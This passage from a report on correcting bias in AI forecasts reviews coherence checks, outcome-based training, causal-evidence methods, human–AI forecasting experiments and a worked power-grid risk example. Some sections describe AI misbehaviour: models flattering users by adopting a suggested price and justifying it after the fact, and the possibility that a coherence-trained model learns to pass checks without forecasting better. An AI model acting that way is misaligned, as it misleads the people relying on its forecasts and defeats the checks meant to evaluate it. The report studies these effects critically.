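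Models with less coherent forecasts also tended to have worse Brier scores. Over all ten rules, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of incoherence. The best single predictor was the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The rule about an event and its opposite is the easiest to check, but it was a much less reliable predictor. Its correlations were 0.60 and 0.67 on questions from forecasting sites, but −0.36 and −0.13 on questions generated from news articles.

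The overall correlation is partly due to stronger models being both more coherent and more accurate. However, error rates on a general knowledge exam predicted Brier scores less well than coherence did, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. The study tested only a few models, all from 2024 or earlier.

Paleka and colleagues tested a procedure for making forecasts coherent, but the repaired forecasts were not reliably more accurate. For the 60% and 50% forecasts, the procedure would compromise between 60% and the 50% implied by the second answer, giving about 55%. Moving from 60% to 55% improves the forecast if the true probability is 20%, but worsens it if the true probability is 70%. A contradiction doesn't show in which direction the answers are wrong, which helps explain why the repairs didn't reliably improve accuracy.

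Some badly biased forecasters pass these checks. One that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules, and one that consistently leans toward good news passes the check on opposites. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be coherent could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better.

Training a model for accuracy also seems to make its forecasts more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of about 52,000 questions made from news articles. Its forecasts became more accurate, and its long-term forecasts also became much more coherent.

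### Rewarding forecasts after the event

In outcome-based training, developers ask a model to forecast whether events would happen after its original training data ended. They show it only information from before each outcome, then score its forecasts against what happened. The reward is usually the negative of the squared error, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

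Suppose the model answers the same question four times, with 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.235. Training makes the two answers with above-average rewards, 60% and 80%, more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. If the event hadn't happened, training would have made 30% and 50% more likely instead.

A single outcome therefore pushes the model toward certainty, but these pushes balance over many questions. If similar events happen with probability q, the expected reward is

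−(p − q)² − q(1 − q),

which is highest when p = q. The model does best by giving the true probability, and it can learn to do so without anyone naming the bias that had kept it from doing so before.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 later questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a larger model on about 5,000 generated questions and reported bigger gains. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened, after grouping similar forecasts:

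| Study and test questions | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025), Polymarket | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), Metaculus | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), generated | 0.243, 0.198 | 0.173, 0.060 |

The "after" scores in the first row use seven runs of the trained model, so averaging may account for some of the gain. When the 2026 study took the median of seven runs of the *untrained* model, calibration error on the Metaculus questions rose slightly, from 0.218 to 0.229, while training halved it. This is good evidence that training removed error that averaging couldn't.

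But these models had a lot of room to improve. The model in the 2026 study started out barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Even after training, the model in the 2025 study was well behind Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast either. Afifi and colleagues trained a model to search for its own evidence, which reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but both were worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

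### What the training corrects

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative successor because it separates finding evidence from turning it into probabilities. The researchers trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events, asking about most of them on several dates. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. The questions often had more than two possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those reported earlier.

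Ye and colleagues then saved the articles that the original and trained models had found, and had each model forecast from both sets. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. Replacing the original model's articles with the trained model's improved either model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the gain came from judging the evidence better, which is the step where a bias such as overconfidence would arise.

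Details of the training method can also bias forecasts. GRPO, a common method, divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the answers to the same question. Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the probability the model learns to give. For a yes-or-no question, when the model's answers already cluster around the right probability, their formula implies that the training target's odds are roughly the square of the right odds. A 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, so the target is 1 to 16, or about 6%. For a 2% risk, the target is about 0.04%.

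The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so someone who only counted right answers would have missed the problem.

### Why rare risks are hard to learn

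The choice of reward matters greatly for rare risks, because errors in forecasting them barely affect a Brier score. Forecasting 0.2% for a risk that is really 2% raises the expected Brier score only about a thirtieth as much as forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50%. With a logarithmic reward, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, the first error lowers the expected reward about 1.4 times as much as the second.

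Future-as-Label used the logarithmic reward, but Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the squared-error reward made training more stable. Even with the squared-error reward, 1,000 questions about 2% risks would include only about 20 events to learn from.

That project trained the version of GPT-OSS-120B that later made up two-fifths of Aitchison and colleagues' best team. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8 on the same 100-point scale. Always answering 18.8%, the share of the previous tournament's events that happened, would have scored 22.3. A model can thus gain a lot by learning how rarely the events in its question set happen, but this could mislead it on questions selected in a different way.

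Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* points out that a lucky guess can receive a higher reward than a well-supported forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* adds that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalizes them. Developers also have to wait for outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live questions as they resolve, which prevents leaks and has improved both accuracy and calibration, but it can't provide outcomes for events in 2040 until they happen.

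### Correcting the steps within a forecast

Recalibration adjusts a finished forecast. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, instead try to correct errors while the forecast is being made. Their system uses a language model to extract dated statements and causal links from documents, and then fixed formulas do three things:

- They give less weight to old evidence, unless it is causally close to the event.
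- They remove chains of causes that largely repeat one another, then combine the rest.
- They blend the result with the model's own forecast, relying more on the causal chains when these are numerous, strong and balanced between both sides.

The second step corrects double counting. Suppose two chains each have a strength of 0.3. If they are independent, their combined strength is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. If both come from the same report, the combined strength should stay at 0.3.

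With DeepSeek-V3, CHAIN reduced the average calibration error on four datasets from 0.163 to 0.105 and the Brier score from 0.244 to 0.179. The best conventional recalibration method lowered them to 0.137 and 0.233. Leaving out CHAIN's second step made both measures worse on all four datasets.

The Brier scores are better evidence than calibration error, because calibration error is unreliable in small samples and each dataset seems to have had only 128 test questions. If 13 events each have a 30% chance, luck alone will typically move the observed rate about 10 points from 30%. CHAIN also had evidence that the direct forecasts lacked, although other systems that retrieved evidence did worse.

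CHAIN may preserve a bias toward heavily reported dangers, because its formula gives more weight to statements that appear in more records.

*CogBias* tested a correction inside the model. Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. They calculated the average difference between the internal states the two kinds of prompt produced, then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the models' internal states as they answered new questions. Biased responses fell by about 28% on judgment problems, which included anchoring problems with percentage answers.

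Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better across all the types of bias tested, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the model in almost any way. The correction for judgment biases also lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by 19 points on average, though Llama's barely changed. The study didn't test availability bias or score any forecasts against real outcomes.

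### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | A known suspect feature that someone can remove | The influence of that feature | Biases from training and unsuspected influences |
| Coherence checks | Several related questions | Contradictions, though often without improving accuracy | Biases that make every answer wrong in a consistent way |
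| Outcome-based training | Thousands of outcomes and the ability to retrain the model | Repeated errors on similar questions | Most errors on rare, distant or unfamiliar risks |
| CHAIN | Dated evidence with causal links | Double counting and outdated evidence | Errors in the sources and the extracted links |
| Changing internal states | Access to the model's internals | Some anchoring, at a possible cost in ability | Biases without suitable example prompts |

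These methods can complement one another. Suppose the true chance of a recession is 10%, and the model answers 30% after reading the colleague's guess. Blinding lowers the forecast to 20%. The new forecast passes a coherence check because the model gives "no recession" 80%, and the two add up to 100%. Someone can detect the remaining 10-point error only by comparing many of the model's 20% forecasts with what happened.

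### Is it still self-correction?

A model with the right tools can run some of these checks itself. It can send the question to a fresh copy without the number that may have biased the forecast, or ask the copy for the chance that the event won't happen and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If it has a record of past forecasts and outcomes, it can calculate its own calibration. These checks compare answers with each other or with outcomes, so they don't require introspection.

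Models don't reliably choose to consult a fresh copy of themselves. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool for calling one. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. They also rarely used it in the sycophancy tests, and when they did, they often gave the copy too little information.

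Consulting a blinded copy of the model counts as self-correction under some definitions but not others. It is similar to a teacher covering the names on essays before grading them, which corrects a possible bias without the teacher ever noticing whether a name affected the grade. The model can produce a better forecast this way, but that isn't evidence that it could have detected the bias by examining its own reasoning. A program that runs the check every time would work at least as well, and wouldn't depend on the model to decide when a check is needed.

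## How should strategy work use AI forecasts?

Strategists can use AI forecasts to explore many possible futures with little effort and to find which ones would change a decision. They shouldn't base an important decision on a single forecast alone. The best correction methods learn from thousands of past outcomes, and a government or company planning ten years ahead has very few to learn from. Experiments also suggest that people often misinterpret forecasts.

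### What makes a question strategic

A tournament question such as "Will this share price be higher in a month?" soon has a clear answer. But in strategy work, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* notes, managers often make choices they can't reverse, and they find out whether their judgment was right long afterward.

Suppose a board makes four forecasts a year, each about a different disaster in the next five years. After ten years, it can fully score only the 20 forecasts from the first five years, which is too few to reveal a bias on rare risks. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

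Acting on a forecast can also make its accuracy harder to judge. If a utility strengthens its defenses because of a forecast and no attack succeeds, the forecast may have been too high, or the defenses may have worked.

Strategic questions often contain vague terms too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial forecasting systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. "Halve" could refer, for example, to the number of colds or to the number of people who catch one. Her answer varied by 5 percentage points depending on her reading, while the two systems differed by 1.8.

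Planners also ask conditional questions, such as how likely a successful attack is if the company doubles its security budget. Companies often spend more after they discover a threat, so attacks could be more common among those that doubled their budgets, even if the spending helped. The planner wants to know the effect of the spending. Astral Codex Ten points out that a user can tell an AI system to forecast that effect, while there is no reliable way to get such a forecast from a prediction market. But nobody can score the answer properly, because we only see what happens under the budget the company chooses.

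*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found that AI forecasts of the effects in economics studies were much more accurate than assuming no effect, or assuming the average effect from other papers. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the description of the research plan was longer. Strategic questions are probably harder to forecast, because a research plan specifies the intervention and the outcome far more precisely than "if we enter the Indian market" does.

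Finally, the person asking for a forecast often has a preferred plan. The writer at Astral Codex Ten asked the same two systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI development, a cause his movement had put money and effort into. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the systems probably don't forecast this kind of question well. He may be right, but a supporter of the plan would want to believe this whether or not it was true, and he admits that it looks bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they challenge his views.

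### Do people forecast better with AI?

In an early trial, a deliberately biased assistant seemed to help people forecast as much as a good one did. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to follow the practices of superforecasters. A second group could consult the same model, but told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

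Errors were 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. The gap between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. Yet the biased assistant's own forecast of migrant arrivals was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant's.

Much of this comes from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which some participants may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The true figure was enormous, so an assistant that led people to enter larger numbers happened to reduce their errors. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the question only after seeing the results, but their reason is plausible.

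The biased assistant still helped, perhaps because discussing numbers made people think harder. However, the control group also had an AI assistant, so the trial doesn't show that either assistant was better than none. The biased assistant may have harmed collective judgment. Excluding the Bitcoin question, a measure of error based on group medians was 0.28 with the biased assistant, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the good assistant.

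Later experiments were less favorable. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and less accurate, while the peer groups became more cautious and more accurate. According to Dataconomy, the ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. But the study covered only one share price over one month, and the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if the price had risen far enough.

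Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot study with 30 live Polymarket questions. Some participants worked without AI, and others used one of four models. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the model:

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
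| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. This is worrying for strategy work, where managers often use AI this way. But that group had only nine people, and Ming didn't assign participants to different ways of using AI. Those who reasoned well with the model also scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method.

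The overall average doesn't depend on how Ming sorted people. The 42 AI users had an average Brier score of about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of people working alone and much worse than the models' own 0.055. Most of them would have done better to submit the model's forecast unchanged. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* reports a similar result for 346 managers and three trained investors, who predicted which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise more money. The best human ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the best model, and adding human judgment to that model's predictions didn't improve their accuracy.

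Both studies suggest that involving a person is not a reliable safeguard by itself. They don't show that strategists should defer to the model, because both used questions that resolved quickly, and human knowledge could add more where the model lacks private information.

Experiments can partly measure how much people defer to AI advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants forecast quantities for a city, then revised their forecasts after receiving advice. When the advice came from two AI sources, participants gave their own first estimate roughly a third of the weight. If all three estimates get equal weight, someone who starts at 5% and hears 20% from both sources will end at 15%. If the two sources run on similar models, that person may have counted one forecast twice.

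Liu and Sinchaisri also show mathematically that an adviser who can predict the AI's answer has a reason to exaggerate in the other direction. Suppose a consultant wants a client to believe a risk is 20% and expects the client's chatbot to estimate 10%. If the client will average the two forecasts, the consultant can produce that belief by saying 30%. Comparing an adviser's forecast with one from a widely available chatbot is therefore a weaker test than it seems.

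### Persuasive explanations

An AI forecast usually comes with a fluent explanation, which can make people trust it more than they should. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied more than 55,000 forecasts with explanations that people wrote for a tournament between 2011 and 2015. In the part of the data with human ratings of the explanations' quality, those ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts. They correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, which was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

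The researchers also had a language model score each explanation for 60 features, such as whether it used a base rate or oversimplified the problem. A combination of these scores had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts, and it was better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. A good explanation is therefore only weak support for a forecast, though a bad one is a reason to doubt it.

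People wrote these explanations, and the signal may be even weaker for AI. A person who mentions a base rate has probably looked for one, but a model can easily imitate the form of good reasoning. The models that became less accurate when told to use Bayesian reasoning seem to have done this.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that GPT-4o's arguments for and against a claim could make it seem more or less plausible to people, and also shifted other models' judgments. A manager who asks only for reasons a plan will succeed is likely to become more confident in it, whether or not the plan is good.

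Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment about affordable housing, models changed between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices when asked to give a rationale first. If a team asks one model for a bare probability and another for a full analysis, some of the difference between their forecasts may come from the requests rather than the models.

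Warnings to readers might reduce overreliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which persistent disclaimers tended to help people rely on AI more appropriately. Other measures also reduced overreliance but slowed decisions, though an hour's delay matters little for a decision that a company makes once in ten years.

### A model that agrees with the manager

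If a manager mentions a number they already have in mind, a model may repeat it with a new justification. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The product brief gave the shirt's costs, target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. When the prompt didn't suggest a price, Claude recommended $64 on average and GPT recommended $57.

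The researchers then added a suggested price and attributed it to a source such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. In one version, the suggestion came before the model answered. In the other, the model answered first, and the user replied, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and gave the suggested price and its source. The study collected more than 350,000 recommendations. These are the results averaged over all sources, with Claude's suggested price first where the two models received different ones:

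| Suggested price | Claude: average change when suggested first | Claude: adopted price after one challenge | GPT: average change when suggested first | GPT: adopted price after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 0% | −$5.26 | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 99.6% | −$4.51 | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 97.5% | +$11.42 | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 63.6% | +$17.76 | 0.8% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 12.6% | +$12.74 | 0% |
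| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% | +$5.55 | 0% |

GPT usually moved further when the suggestion came first, while Claude gave way far more often when challenged. Within five challenges, Claude adopted the $160 price in 83% of conversations and GPT in none. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and wrote that the shirt's cotton, certification and guarantee placed it in the luxury range.

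Some of this deference is reasonable. A T-shirt has no single correct price, and a manager who suggests $78 may know something that isn't in the brief. Adopting $160 on an intern's word is much harder to defend, because the brief placed the shirt in a cheaper category. Once the user challenged Claude, the source of the suggested price made little difference. At $78, Claude adopted the intern's price 94.8% of the time and McKinsey's 99.8%. GPT's corresponding rates at $70 were 15.2% and 67.0%.

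Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that simply asking "Are you sure?" can overturn Claude's answer, but every challenge in the experiment also repeated the suggested price, so the study doesn't show what the question would do by itself. Larger models might also resist such challenges better. Even so, a manager who mentions a number and then hears it back from the model should not count it as a second opinion.

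When the brief omitted the target margin and the cost of finding customers, the models did not become more independent, and Claude adopted the $78 price on the first prompt 27.2% of the time, up from 14.8%. Strategic briefs are often vaguer than this one, so they may make it even easier for a model to justify whatever the user suggests.

### The same odds in different words

Wording can change how much risk a model takes, even when the prompt states all the probabilities. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) collected 2,550 decisions from five models. Each scenario offered a safe option and two riskier ones with the same expected value. One version described possible gains, and the other described losses to prevent.

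In a maritime crisis, the models chose to match a rival's move instead of negotiating in 45% of responses when the wording emphasized gains and 75% when it emphasized losses. In a border dispute, the figures were 32.5% and 74.8%. The effect was small in a trade dispute and reversed in a career decision, where models chose the safe option much more often when the wording emphasized losses. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form.

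The largest effect came from a sports scenario, but it is less convincing. The models chose the safest play 89% of the time when the game was tied, and the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind with two minutes left. Although the plays had equal expected points, a team that far behind has little use for a safe half point, so taking more risk is good strategy.

The results are a good reason to keep the probability separate from the recommendation, although these models are now old and the gain and loss versions of the other scenarios may also have implied different stakes. A team can ask the model for the probability, then compare the options itself with ordinary arithmetic. If it also wants the model's recommendation, it should ask once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, because an answer that changes reflects the wording as well as the risk.

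### How much should strategists rely on AI?

The main argument for using AI forecasts heavily is their low cost. The forecast about colds took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An organization that could previously afford forecasts on one or two questions can now ask hundreds, including several versions of each. On short-term questions with clear answers, the best systems also have track records comparable to those of the best human forecasters, although Good Judgment objects to the human baseline in one of the main comparisons.

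Many planners use no explicit forecast. Without an imperfect AI forecast, they would often rely on an executive's intuition, which has its own biases and usually leaves no record that anyone can check.

The case for restraint is strongest when many decisions rest on the same model. Suppose an agency makes 20 decisions, and each has a 10% chance of resting on a badly understated risk. If 20 advisers make independent mistakes, two decisions will be affected on average, and the chance that ten or more will be is about 1 in 140,000. If one model advises on all 20 and has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it badly understate the risk every time, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 decisions will be affected.

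The same problem could spread across organizations that use the same few models. If every bank asks the same model about the risk of a crash, for example, they may all prepare for the same scenario. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the group less accurate. Fortune (2023) reported that consultants who used ChatGPT for creative work produced ideas that were 41% less diverse.

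AI forecasts need little caution in low-stakes uses, such as listing overlooked risks or deciding which ones to study further, because a mistake there wastes only some research time. Caution matters more when the choice is expensive and hard to reverse and the forecast is close to the point where the decision would change.

### A worked example: an attack on the power grid

Suppose a utility is considering a $6 million backup control system and wants to know the chance of a major cyberattack on its power grid within five years. A successful attack would cost $400 million, and engineers think the backup would prevent half of that loss. All these figures are invented.

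**The team should define the event and the decision.** "Major cyberattack" could mean a stolen password or a week without electricity, so the team writes: "Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031, a cyberattack will cause at least 100,000 of this utility's customers to lose power for at least 24 hours, according to the national regulator." The definition should also cover unclear cases, such as operators shutting down the grid themselves after finding an intruder. It has to match the loss that the backup would reduce. A forecast for the whole country would be too high for a decision about one utility.

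The backup is worth buying if the probability times $200 million exceeds $6 million, which means a probability above 3%. The team writes this threshold down before it sees any forecast, so that it is harder to move later to suit a preferred plan. The example of the colds shows why definitions matter, but the advice to fix the threshold first is an inference.

**The first estimate should be blind.** The team sends the question to a model in five fresh sessions and records the median. The prompt leaves out the backup, the 3% threshold, the chief executive's opinion and any consultant's figure. Hiding the threshold matters because, in Betley and colleagues' experiments, some models' estimates shifted toward the side that benefited a good cause. The team should ask for an explanation in the same way in every session.

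Nobody should argue with the model for a different number in the same session. If an engineer thinks the model has missed a fact, the team can add the fact to the question and start a new session, without saying which way the answer should move. Experiments on decisions about people and on personal disputes support blinding, and the pricing study supports saving the first answer. Applying either practice to rare risks is an inference from those results.

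**Ask for the complement and other time spans.** In new sessions, the team asks for the chance that no such attack will happen in five years and for the chance of an attack in the first year. It converts the one-year answer into a five-year risk by assuming that the yearly risk stays constant. The team then repeats the questions with models from two other companies:

| Model | Direct five-year forecast | Implied by the chance of no attack | Implied by the one-year forecast |
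|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 7% | 9.6% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |
| C | 6% | 9% | 4.9% |

Model A gave a 93% chance of no attack, which implies a 7% chance of an attack rather than 4%. It also put the first-year risk at 2%. If that and the five-year risk of 4% are both right, the risk must fall to about 0.5% a year after the first year. That could be reasonable if the utility is about to replace a vulnerable system, but otherwise it suggests that one of the answers is wrong.

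There is good evidence that such checks reveal contradictions, but little evidence that resolving them makes forecasts more accurate. One prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested in 2025 had models estimate the risk for each period and combine the results, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy. The strategy team should therefore use the contradictions to widen its range of estimates, not to calculate a supposedly correct answer.

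**The team should record the spread of forecasts and look for its cause.** The forecasts run from 2% to 9.6%, but all three models could share an error, so this range isn't a confidence interval. The team should also ask whether the systems adjust their forecasts automatically, since a formula that improves ordinary forecasts can reduce a 2% forecast to almost zero.

Someone should then find out why models B and C disagree. Perhaps C counted break-ins that never interrupted the power supply, while B counted only blackouts. In that case, B's base rate fits the definition better. The AIA Forecaster improved slightly when it searched for facts to settle disagreements, which gives this step some experimental support. Some evidence also supports using different models.

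**Strategy teams should test the decision across the spread.** At 2%, the backup would save $4 million on average and cost $6 million, an expected loss of $2 million. At 9.6%, it would save $19.2 million, an expected gain of $13.2 million. The better choice changes within the spread, but wrongly skipping the backup has a higher expected cost than wrongly buying it. Assuming one of these two probabilities is right, the team should buy the backup if it thinks there is at least a 13% chance that it's the higher one.

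Suppose the utility could also buy a $500,000 monitoring service that would prevent a tenth of the loss. The service is worth buying at any risk above 1.25%, and every forecast in the table is higher than that. The utility can therefore buy it without deciding which model is right, unless all three greatly overstate the risk.

The engineers' claim that the backup would prevent half the loss is also a forecast and deserves the same scrutiny. If the backup would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold for buying it rises from 3% to 6%, and several answers that supported buying it no longer do. The team may learn more by testing the backup than by asking another model about attackers.

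This last step is arithmetic, so it needs no experimental support, but nobody seems to have tested whether organizations that follow the whole procedure make better decisions.

**The team should add a question that resolves soon.** It can't score the five-year forecast in time to learn much from it, but it can link the forecast to an earlier event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a possible future study found that AI gave people a fivefold benefit in laboratory biology. Planners could then revise their estimate of the outbreak risk when the study's result arrived.

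The utility could likewise ask for the chance that an intruder will reach the control systems of any similar company within a year, and how the five-year risk would change if that happened. This is an inference from the biology example, and the assumed link between the two events could be wrong. But after a year, the team could score the one-year forecast and would have a reason, agreed in advance, to raise or lower the five-year forecast.
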